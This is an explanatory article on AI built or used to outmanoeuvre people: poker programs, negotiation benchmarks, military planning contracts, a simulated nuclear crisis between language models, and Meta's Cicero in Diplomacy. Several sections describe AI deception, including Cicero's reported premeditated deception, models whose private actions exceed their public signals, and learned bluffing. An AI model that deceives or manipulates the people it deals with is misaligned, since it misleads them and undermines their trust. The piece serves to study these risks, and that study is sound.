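# Are researchers building AI to outmanoeuvre people in negotiation and strategy, and why does it matter for safety?

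## What counts as building an AI to outmanoeuvre people

An artificial intelligence (AI) system outmanoeuvres a person when their interests conflict and the system gets the better result. The conflict might be a card game, a haggle over the price of a house or an attempt to change someone's vote. Researchers have pitted programs against opponents for decades, first at backgammon and chess and later at Go, poker and the video game StarCraft. While those programs competed by moving pieces or placing bets, language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own, can compete through conversation, where most bargaining and nearly all persuasion happens.

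Whether researchers are building AI for this purpose is really three questions, because three sorts of work go by the same description.

The clearest case is a purpose-built system, which its makers train or configure mainly to win one kind of contest. Examples include a poker program and a language model that is rewarded in training for getting a low price. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of systems that had learned to mislead, makes much the same distinction between "special-use" and general-purpose systems.

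Other researchers build tools that measure the skill or help people resist it. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) turned exercises from a business-school negotiation course into a benchmark, a standard test anyone can use to compare models. They collected more than 25,000 negotiations between models and 167 sessions involving people. Their stated aim was to make the risks of manipulation and deception measurable. This group also includes attempts to build lie detectors that work from a model's internal activity.

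Developers can produce a negotiator without setting out to build one, because general-purpose language models, which are trained for many tasks and used as assistants, can negotiate without special training. When business students tried to sell a property to GPT-5, an off-the-shelf OpenAI model, it took an average of 60.3% of the value to be divided. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 extra help with planning in some sessions, but it also beat the students without that help.

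The boundaries between these categories are blurry. In an afternoon, someone can turn an ordinary assistant into a system built to win negotiations by writing a page of instructions telling it to drive a hard bargain, without training the model any further.

### How far the interests conflict

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, sorts situations by how much the players' interests overlap. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a range from situations where any gain for one player is a gain for the others to those where one player's gain always comes with another's loss. Two people trying to find each other in a crowded station are in the first kind of situation.

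The best-known form of pure conflict is the zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states this as the condition that all the players' rewards always add up to zero. Chess meets this condition if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Mixed-motive games lie between pure conflict and pure cooperation, because the parties gain from agreeing but compete over how to divide the gain.

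Mixed-motive games are much more common than games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the smallest interesting case, two players with two options each. If each player ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players share some interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by combining against the third.

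Even so, AI research has shown a particular interest in pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. Around 10–15% of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to multi-agent work went to studies of conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers. Keywords are a crude way to classify papers, and 15% is a small share, but the gap is large. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests some reasons for it. Zero-sum games have a clear winner, so they are exciting and easy to score. Their mathematics is also simpler, and playing increasingly skilled opponents provides a ready-made training curriculum.

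It follows that a long run of victories at zero-sum games is weaker evidence about negotiation than it looks.

### Training a program to win

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule chosen by the designer returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal settings to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For a haggling program, the reward might be the money saved. Anything the rule leaves out, such as whether the program told the truth, affects training only if it happens to change the reward.

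Self-play means training a system against copies of itself. When one copy finds a weakness in the other, training rewards the other for fixing it, so the opposition improves as fast as the program does, without the need for a human opponent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect as critical to superhuman systems such as the Go program AlphaGo.

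In many games the goal is an equilibrium strategy, which is one of a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each shape at random with equal probability. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. In every finite two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures the best average result a player can guarantee against any opponent, and it requires no insight into that opponent.

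In mixed-motive games, players can each follow an equilibrium strategy and still all do badly. An example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, both drivers get 1 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If they crash, both get 0. It is an equilibrium for either driver to go straight while the other swerves. But if each driver plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and get 0.

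Doing well in Chicken therefore takes abilities that rock-paper-scissors does not. Two of these, which negotiators also rely on, are social reading (inferring what others know, want or will do) and social influence (changing what they believe or decide).

### A bargain in numbers

Suppose a seller needs at least 40 for a second-hand machine and a buyer can pay up to 60. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Each depends on that party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what they can get if the talks fail. If a dealer will pay the seller 40, the seller has no reason to accept 39 from this buyer. The prices between 40 and 60 are the bargaining zone, where both parties do better by agreeing than by leaving. If the buyer could pay only 35, there would be no zone, and no amount of negotiating skill should produce a deal.

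Surplus is the total value an agreement creates beyond what the parties would have without it. Here it is 60 − 40 = 20 whatever the price, and the price determines how the parties split it. At 45, the buyer pays 15 less than their limit and the seller receives 5 more than theirs, so the buyer gets 15 of the 20, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues score negotiators the same way, dividing each party's gain over its BATNA by the sum of both gains.

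Pushing the price up or down is claiming value. Creating value means making the surplus bigger, which usually requires a second issue to trade. Suppose the buyer would pay 10 extra to have the machine this week, and delivering it that soon costs the seller 2. Including delivery raises the surplus from 20 to 28. At a price of 50 with delivery, the buyer gains 20 and the seller gains 8, and both prefer this to the sale at 45 without delivery.

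Zhu and colleagues class haggling over a single price as zero-sum, which is right as long as the parties settle. But a seller who holds out for 59 may drive the buyer away, and then both sides lose the 20 they could have shared. Strictly speaking, then, even haggling over one price is a mixed-motive game, and the threat of walking away matters because doing so would hurt both parties.

Much of a negotiation is a contest over private information. A buyer who learns that the seller will accept as little as 40 can offer 41 and wait. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School advises negotiators to hold off on revealing their best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), even a very strong one. It also advises them to expect the other side to disparage that alternative, since the other side gains if negotiators come to think less of their alternatives.

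### Deception without mind-reading

Suppose the seller claims a minimum of 55. The buyer believes it and pays 56, so the seller gets 16 of the 20. Most people would call that claim a lie if the seller were human.

What if the seller is a program? Lying ordinarily involves an intention to mislead, and whether programs have intentions is a matter of dispute. Researchers who study the problem tend to step around it. Park and colleagues look for a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs in others and serves some end other than the truth. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, spell out a test with a sender and a receiver. The receiver comes to hold a belief at odds with the sender's own and acts sensibly on it, and the action benefits the sender or could do so. (A test that mentions the sender's "belief" has not quite escaped psychology,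 but it does at least drop the intention.)

Mere errors should not count. Language models sometimes make up references, and these may please the user. Chen and colleagues would call this deception only if such falsehoods recur in similar situations, become more likely when they benefit the model, and change what the receiver does.

Deception here means behaviour that systematically leads others to false beliefs and benefits the system, whether or not there is conscious intent. A poker bluff qualifies even though all the players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing, so calling something deception does not by itself imply wrongdoing. The definition's boundary is also unclear. Chen and colleagues allow that strategic silence can deceive, which puts a seller who merely keeps quiet about a limit of 40 close to the line. Researchers who count lies have to decide where to draw that line,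 and a "lie rate" means little to readers who don't know what they decided.

### Four questions to ask of any system

Poker programs, haggling models and persuasive chatbots have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable.

1. What did the builders say the system was for?
2. What did its training maximise?
3. Did anyone test it against people?
4. What else did the training change?

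The question about people matters because self-play and simulated opponents can make a system look better than it is. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that got on well with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, who would, for example, inch forward at junctions. A program that has only bargained with copies of itself may have similar trouble with people. The question about other changes is about side effects, such as whether a model rewarded for low prices also becomes less truthful, in the negotiation or elsewhere.

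Builders usually state a system's purpose, but that isn't enough to decide whether they built it to outmanoeuvre people, because training responds to the scoring rule rather than to what the builders hoped for. Meta said it had trained Cicero, an AI that negotiated with people in the game Diplomacy, to be largely honest, but Park and colleagues found premeditated deception in its game records.

Skills developed for one purpose can also serve another. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the same understanding of another party that reveals a good trade will also reveal a weakness, and that a negotiator who can make credible promises can also make credible threats. They also give an example of work on pure conflict helping with cooperation. Research on poker programs produced a technique called counterfactual regret minimisation, which other researchers later used to improve performance in mixed-motive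 settings, where cooperation is possible.

Research meant to measure how well models negotiate can also make them better at it. There is no reason to doubt that Zhu and colleagues' purpose was evaluation. But besides testing unmodified models, they wrote extra steps that had a model track the other side's perspective and plan its tactics each round. These steps made the weaker models much better negotiators, and the researchers committed to publishing their code and prompts.

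The safety claim is that AI systems trained to beat opponents carry risks that general assistants do not. On this view, such training also makes a system more prone to deception, aggression or other misalignment (behaviour that departs from what its developers or users want), perhaps even outside the contest. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that competitive training might select for such traits, but that the questions that would test this idea were largely unanswered.

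## From poker programs to defence planning

In January 2017 a program called Libratus beat each of four leading specialists at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University. Two years later their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables.

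Poker attracts researchers because the players hide their cards. The value of a bet depends on what the opponent holds and on what the opponent takes the bet to mean. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, argue that no other popular pastime captures the problem of hidden information so well, and they mention that people already apply the same theory to auctions, cybersecurity and pricing. They studied poker for these reasons, although the programs themselves maximised chips.

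### Learning from regret

The learning method builds on a simple rule called regret matching. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose the program plays rock against paper in the first round and scores −1. Paper would have tied, scoring 1 more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 more. The program adds these differences, called regrets, to a running total for each option. In the next round it picks each option with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring any total below zero, so it plays scissors two-thirds of the time, paper one-third and rock never.

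Suppose it then plays scissors against rock. Rock would have been 1 better and paper 2 better, so the totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If two copies continue playing this way, their choices keep shifting, but each copy's average over all the rounds approaches one-third for each shape, which is the equilibrium strategy.

Poker is harder because one decision leads to another and the player cannot tell which cards the opponent has. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) deals with this by keeping separate totals for every decision point as the player sees it, meaning the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. For a decision point I and an action a, the total after T rounds is

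R(I, a) = the sum, over rounds t = 1 to T, of [v_t(I, a) − v_t(I)]

Here v_t(I, a) is the expected payoff from taking action a at that point in round t, and v_t(I) is the expected payoff from the mix of actions the program was then using. The calculation weights both by the chance that the cards and the opponents' choices would lead to I if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. Driving down the average regret at every decision point drives it down for the whole game, and in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategy then converges to an equilibrium.

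Pluribus used a sampling version of CFR. It dealt a hand to copies of itself, played it out, then went back through one player's decisions and simulated what each alternative would have earned. It could do this because it had access to every copy's strategy. It began by playing at random and used no records of human play. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144 to rent.

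The researchers simplified the game to reduce the computation needed. Pluribus considered between 1 and 14 bet sizes at a time instead of every whole-dollar amount from $100 to $10,000, and it treated similar hands, such as a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight, as the same.

### Searching during the hand

This self-play produces a rough plan for the entire game, called the blueprint. Real opponents soon make bets the blueprint doesn't cover, such as $150 when the program has prepared for $100 and $200.

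Libratus handled this by computing a more detailed strategy as the hand went on. It did so when play reached the third of the four betting rounds and again after every later bet by the opponent, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that the technique required too much computation to use earlier, because each calculation ran to the end of the hand.

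Chess programs save computation by looking a few moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting position is. This method breaks down when information is hidden, because the value of a position then depends on how the program reached it. For example, suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses first, in secret. If it looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will then play the equilibrium strategy, it calculates that rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero. It might as well play rock every time, and an opponent who notices will play paper every time.

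Pluribus avoids the problem by letting every player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand from the point where the search stops. These are the blueprint and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided plan will do badly against at least one of them, so the search produces a more balanced one. Before acting, the program also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, because opponents will interpret a bet in light of all of them.

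In six-player poker, the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games no longer applies. As in Chicken, players who each aim for a different equilibrium can fail to reach any equilibrium. (Diplomacy, the seven-player game that Cicero learned, has the same problem.) Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that beat people in practice, with no guarantee that its strategy was an equilibrium.

### The matches against professionals

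Libratus and its four opponents played 120,000 hands. The magazine Nautilus reported that the program finished about $1.8 million ahead in simulated money, or roughly $15 a hand. Dong Kim, who lost the least, said it felt as though the program could see his cards.

Pluribus played against professionals in two tests. In one, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13. In the other, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program, which could not collude. All of these players had won more than $1 million at poker.

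The standard measure of success in poker is thousandths of a big blind won per hand. The big blind is a forced bet that starts the pot, and here it was $100. Pluribus won 48 thousandths per hand against the five professionals and 32 against Ferguson and Elias. Facebook AI, which helped to develop the program, estimated that the win rate against the five professionals was worth about $5 a hand at a dollar a chip.

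These margins are uncertain, even though the researchers used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck. The standard error on the margin of 48 was 25, so a conventional 95% range runs from about −1 to 97. The researchers used a one-sided test of whether the program was ahead and got a p-value of 0.028. It is reasonable to believe that Pluribus was the better player, but hard to say by how much. The results against Ferguson alone fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

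Neither match shows much about reading people. Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not track its opponents' habits. The professionals could study how it played, but they found no weakness they could exploit. Brown and Sandholm contrast this with the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, where people learned to beat programs that had at first beaten the best players. They suggest that the methods used to train those programs did not guarantee reaching an equilibrium.

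### Why a program that only wants chips will bluff

In a simplified poker example, two players reach the last bet of a hand with one chip in the pot. The bettor has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one the other half. The opponent's hand is in between. The bettor can bet one chip or show the cards without betting. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in one chip too.

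An honest bettor, who bets only with the strong hand, does poorly. The opponent learns to fold to every bet, so strong hands win only the pot of 1, weak hands win nothing, and the bettor's average winnings are 0.5.

Now let a share x of the bets be bluffs. Calling wins 2 against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 1 against a strong hand, so on average it earns

2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1

This is zero when x = 1/3, so calling and folding are then equally good. The opponent should always fold if fewer than one bet in three is a bluff, and always call if more than one in three is.

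The opponent also has to balance calling and folding. If they call a share c of the bets, a bluff wins 1 when they fold and loses 1 when they call, so it earns (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c on average. This is zero when c = 1/2, so if the opponent calls half the time, bluffing does no better or worse than giving up.

At these rates, the bettor bets every strong hand and bluffs with half of the weak ones. Strong hands now earn 1 when the opponent folds and 2 when the opponent calls, for an average of 1.5. Weak hands still earn zero on average. The bettor's overall average rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the whole increase comes from the strong hands, which get called only because the bettor sometimes bluffs. For a bet of size b into a pot of 1, a fraction b/(1 + 2b) of the bets should be bluffs and the opponent should call with probability 1/(1 + b), so larger bets should be bluffs more often.

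A program that starts from random play and tries to win chips will learn to bluff because bluffing wins chips, an explanation that requires no assumptions about lying, psychology or people. This matters for safety because developers can get misleading behaviour without explicitly rewarding it or giving the program human examples to copy.

Bluffing of this kind fits the definition of deception given earlier, because an opponent who folds the better hand has been fooled about that hand and the bettor gains. Yet an opponent who knows that exactly a third of the bets are bluffs can do no better than one who is guessing. The bluff works by leaving the opponent uncertain, whereas a seller who claims a minimum of 55 when it is really 40 needs the buyer to believe something false.

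The derivation also cannot show that a system would mislead anyone outside the game. Pluribus can only fold, call or raise. It can't use language to lie, and it has no other task in which a bad habit could appear, so there is almost nothing to say about what else the training changed in poker programs.

### Hidden armies

By 2025, the main obstacle to extending these methods was the amount of hidden information. A Texas hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands, few enough for a program to consider them all. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the other's flag, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. An earlier industry project had used millions of dollars' worth of computing on Stratego without surpassing the best human players.

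Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, achieved this with a program called Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. One neural network learns by self-play to set out the pieces and another to move them. In games with hidden information, self-play tends to cycle because each new strategy prompts a counter-strategy, so the researchers damped the learning, strongly at first and less later, and matched the size of each learning step to the damping. A further network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos samples plausible arrangements from this network rather than going through every one, tests its candidate moves against them and adjusts its choice.

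Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and whom one veteran of the game calls the best player ever. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him and had time between games to look for weaknesses. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played it 40 times and won twice.

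Twenty games against one man is a small test, and the researchers point out that the games were not independent. Still, the margin is very large for a game in which top players expect to lose regularly through bad luck.

The method keeps needing less computing power. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play an online war game in seven days on four graphics processors, using only wins and losses as the reward. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

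The technique is not inherently hostile either. Sokota and colleagues used the same approach to set records at Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Ataraxos was an adversary because of its reward. The researchers also say that using the approach elsewhere requires a fast and accurate simulator of the problem. Stratego has one because its rules define everything that can happen in the game, but there is no such simulator for war.

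### Strategy Robot and the military contracts

The military connection was there before Pluribus played a hand. The US Army Research Office helped to pay for the research, and two companies in which Brown and Sandholm had stakes held exclusive licences to the laboratory code that makes up most of the program. One of the companies was Strategy Robot. (The researchers kept the Pluribus code private, on the grounds that people play poker for money.)

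Sandholm founded Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt the technology for government uses, including war games and simulations for military planning. *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* (Simonite, 2019) reported that in August 2018 the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, in support of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that seeks to work with technology firms.

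More is public about a later contract. HigherGov's *Computational Game Theory AI Solution with a Clear Air Force Stakeholder Need*, an entry in a database of government contracts, shows that the Air Force Research Laboratory hired Strategy Robot in December 2020 and that the work ended in August 2022, with the full $2.7 million committed. In its pitch, the company said that most military settings are games of imperfect information, but that planners explore them with simulations, tabletop exercises or "gut feel". It also claimed to have been working since November 2018 on a planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer.

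The armed forces paid for this work, and at least one contract ran to completion. The contract record contains no test result, so it doesn't show whether the work produced better plans. There is no military equivalent of the 120,000 poker hands that let anyone judge Libratus.

Others have tried to borrow from video games. In 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, started a programme called Gamebreaker to have AI find out what unbalances commercial war games. Game designers can use this information to keep games fair, while a commander could use it to gain an advantage over an opponent. In a research notice, AFRL, the Air Force laboratory, likewise proposed video-game-playing methods as a possible way to help planners during a battle. Charles River Analytics, a contractor, reports that DARPA awarded it $9.9 million, after an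 initial $4 million, for automated strategies to rival human experts at planning complex operations. The company itself describes the initial phase as a success.

### Kallisti and the search for an opponent's beliefs

Equilibrium methods let a poker program ignore what its opponents are like, because the rules fix what every player wants, which is chips. In a real conflict, the adversary's aims are among the things a planner most needs to know, and a strategy computed from the wrong aims is not guaranteed to work.

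DARPA's Kallisti programme aims to supply that missing piece. It began as a notice entitled *Theory of Mind*, the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want. The notice sought ways to help decision-makers choose strategies for "deterring or incentivizing actions by adversaries". The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* (2025) reported that the agency had changed the name by late January 2025. In Greek myth, "kallisti" ("to the fairest") was the inscription on the golden apple that led to the Trojan War.

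In the solicitation, DARPA (2025) asked for algorithms that would model what an adversary believes about its surroundings, how it weighs risk and reward, and what strategies it uses to get the outcomes it wants. People would then combine these models with their own expertise to explore possible courses of action in simulation. Modelling an adversary this way is social reading, in the sense used earlier. Its purpose is influence, because deterring someone means changing what they decide.

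The project appears more ambitious in some notices than in others. DARPA's invitation to a meeting for bidders on 7 February 2025 refers to modelling the awareness of an adversarial "platform", which in military usage is usually a ship, an aircraft or a vehicle. Predicting what a submarine's crew have detected is far easier than predicting what a head of state will do.

Proposals were due on 4 April 2025. An online listing of DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025) gives no award date. These documents describe what DARPA wanted to buy, and are not evidence that an algorithmic theory of mind works or that anyone has built one.

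The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made this work more prominent by setting up several "pace-setting projects", including Ender's Foundry, for AI-driven military simulation. DARPA presents its solicitation *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* as an implementation of Ender's Foundry. The 24-month programme is to search for many different good strategies instead of a single best one, so that commanders have some choice and are harder for adversaries to predict. Poker programs randomise for a similar reason. The solicitation lists game theory among the methods DARPA would consider.

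A smaller call from the same year is much closer to poker. Between May and June 2026, the Department of Defense (2026) invited small businesses to propose an engine that learns by self-play to compute approximate equilibria in large zero-sum games with hidden information. The engine was to show "dominant performance over expert human planners" and run on modest computers. According to a military solicitation carried by G2Xchange, such methods are appealing because machine learning usually needs large sets of labelled examples, which do not exist for wars that have not happened.

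Self-play does remove the need for examples, but its results then depend entirely on whether the simulator correctly models a war that has never been fought. Treating the conflict as zero-sum is a further assumption. Two nuclear powers both lose if they blunder into a nuclear war, so a planner that counts each side's loss as the other's gain leaves out the main reason for restraint.

The Pentagon has also funded wargaming software, as Fore reported in August 2026 in *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming*. But wargaming is a broad category, and a contract to modernise it need not involve a program that plays to win.

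### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested whether three general-purpose models would play this sort of game hard without being trained for it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cast OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

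On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, to imitate the confusion of a real crisis.

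The models escalated a great deal. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. GPT-5.2 lost all 4 of its open-ended games, mostly by holding back while its opponents advanced, but won 6 of its 8 games with a deadline. Payne suggests that safety training had made GPT-5.2 restrained except when defeat was imminent, though he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

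All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked something less extreme and the accident rule did the rest. (Three of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text contradicts them and names the lesser options it picked.)

Some of this behaviour may be due to the game rather than the models, because the rules reward escalation directly. On each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory from the other in proportion to the gap between their actions, and a large enough lead wins. A concession gives up ground and gets nothing in return, so it is not very surprising that no model made one. The briefings also encouraged this behaviour. They described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable, which makes it less remarkable that a model playing that leader wrote of unpredictability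 as a tool.

Payne's best reply is that the models behaved differently from one another under the same rules, and that each kept its style whichever country it played. This is a good reason to think the differences between models are real, but it does not justify drawing conclusions from the overall level of escalation. The obvious comparison for that is with people playing the same game, and no people played it. Payne does cite an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

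The evidence of deception also needs careful interpretation. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, and exceeded them 70% of the time in the middle range and 60% at the highest levels. Payne reads this as building trust and then exploiting it. But the paper is inconsistent about when each side saw the other's signal. According to one appendix, this happened only on the following turn, when the action was also visible, while another passage treats the signal as a message within the turn. If the appendix is right, a false signal could not have misled the other side about the action it accompanied. It could only have worked by shaping the sender's reputation for later turns, and the mismatch rate does not measure whether that happened.

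Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be cleanly separated from the scenarios' other features. He recommends testing a model's restraint under different time pressures. This advice holds despite both limitations, because a trial using only open-ended games would have made GPT-5.2 look reliably cautious.

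## Cicero, the Diplomacy player that negotiated with people

Cicero, a program that Meta announced in November 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English, whereas Payne's models exchanged signals only with each other.

Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers just before the First World War. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of these wins outright. Each turn begins with private one-to-one conversations. Then all the players simultaneously submit orders for each army or fleet to hold its position, move, support another unit or carry an army across water.

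Players negotiate because they need each other's support. An attack with no more support than the defence usually ends in a standoff, so players rarely make much progress alone. A player may support someone else's unit, which lets two players who cooperate take territory that neither could take separately. But nothing enforces their agreement, so a neighbour who promised support may attack instead, and the victim finds out only when everyone's orders take effect.

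Most games end without an outright winner. When that happened in the games Cicero played, each player got a share of the score proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held.

### Predicting what people will do

Self-play, the method behind Pluribus, doesn't work well in Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that copies of a program can settle on habits that work among themselves but make no sense to people. Their earlier self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of the game. It did poorly in games with several human players, even without any conversation, because it didn't behave as a human ally would expect.

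They therefore divided the work between a planner, which chose the moves, and a language model, which wrote messages about them. The language model learned by imitating 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. Only the planner was rewarded for winning during training.

The planner starts with a model that imitates human players. This model predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far. For example, if England has just agreed to withdraw a fleet, the model assigns a higher probability to a withdrawal.

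An agent that only imitates people is easy to exploit. Meta AI (2022) gives the example of a player who thanks Cicero for agreeing to leave Paris when it never agreed to. In the training games, people mostly wrote messages like that after real agreements, so a pure imitator might leave Paris.

Cicero corrects for this with an algorithm called piKL. The algorithm assumes that each player i wants a high payoff but also tends to play as the imitation model predicts. It gives each player the following objective:

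U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, the probability of each possible set of orders, and π_−i is the other players' policies. The first term, u_i, is the player's expected payoff. In the second term, τ_i is the imitation model's prediction, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy departs from it, with zero meaning no departure. λ scales the penalty for departing.

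If the other players' policies stay fixed, the policy that maximises this objective gives each set of orders a probability proportional to

τ_i(a) × exp(u_i(a) / λ)

where u_i(a) is the expected payoff from orders a. Suppose the imitation model thinks there is a 90% chance that England will keep a promise and a 10% chance that it will attack. Suppose also that attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.05, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. If λ is 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to about 15%. If λ is 0.01, it rises to 94%. This is how Cicero protects itself from liars. It has no lie detector, but it stops relying on a promise when breaking it would pay well enough.

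Each player's best policy depends on the other players' policies, so piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results. The payoffs come from a separate model, which the researchers trained by self-play with a similar penalty to keep it close to human play. They left conversation out of this training because simulating it would have taken too much computing power.

Finally, Cicero chooses its own orders by adding λ log τ_i(a) to the expected payoff of each option and taking the highest total. Here, τ_i(a) is the probability the imitation model gives to that option, and λ is only 0.003. If the model gives a 90% chance to the orders that keep Cicero's word and 10% to the orders that break it, Cicero will break its word when doing so raises the expected payoff by about 0.007, which is less than 1% of the points in a game. The formula has no separate penalty for breaking a promise.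 Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game, so the planner had no direct way to account for the harm of losing an ally's trust.

### Turning a plan into a message

To write about a plan, the language model needed training examples that paired messages with plans. The records of the old games contained only messages and moves, and the moves did not always match the messages because some players had lied.

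The researchers trained another model to work out which moves each message implied. They first removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. They identified these by estimating how likely someone was to complain of a lie on the next turn. They then used the model to label the messages. If a player had falsely promised to stay out of Belgium, the label would ideally be "stay out of Belgium", whatever the player went on to do. The language model learned to write that promise when staying out was the plan.

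When Cicero writes a message, it gives its language model the orders it currently intends to submit, along with orders for the recipient. Of the orders the recipient might plausibly choose, it picks the ones best for Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues say that using Cicero's real orders maximises its honesty, at the risk of telling a neighbour about a coming attack.

Several filters then check the candidate messages. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense. Another filter rejects messages that would make Cicero's planned move seem less likely, and it caught 13 of the 20 mismatches in a small test. A third filter estimates how each of eight candidates would change the recipient's behaviour. When the choice matters enough, it discards the three worst for Cicero.

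The last of these filters can block a message that would reveal an attack. It is also the part of Cicero that comes closest to calculated social influence. Brown and colleagues describe it as choosing messages that "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent".

### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. It sent 5,277 messages and faced 82 different people.

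Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's high scores lowered its opponents' average. A fairer comparison is 14.3%, an even split among the seven players, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

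The opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers did not identify Cicero until they had finished the study. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass for a person, and they expected people to treat it differently if they knew. In an earlier experiment without conversation, some players had tried to find the program to attack it. This time no one mentioned a suspicion during play, though one person did in a chat after a game.

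### Honest when sent

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further and said Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

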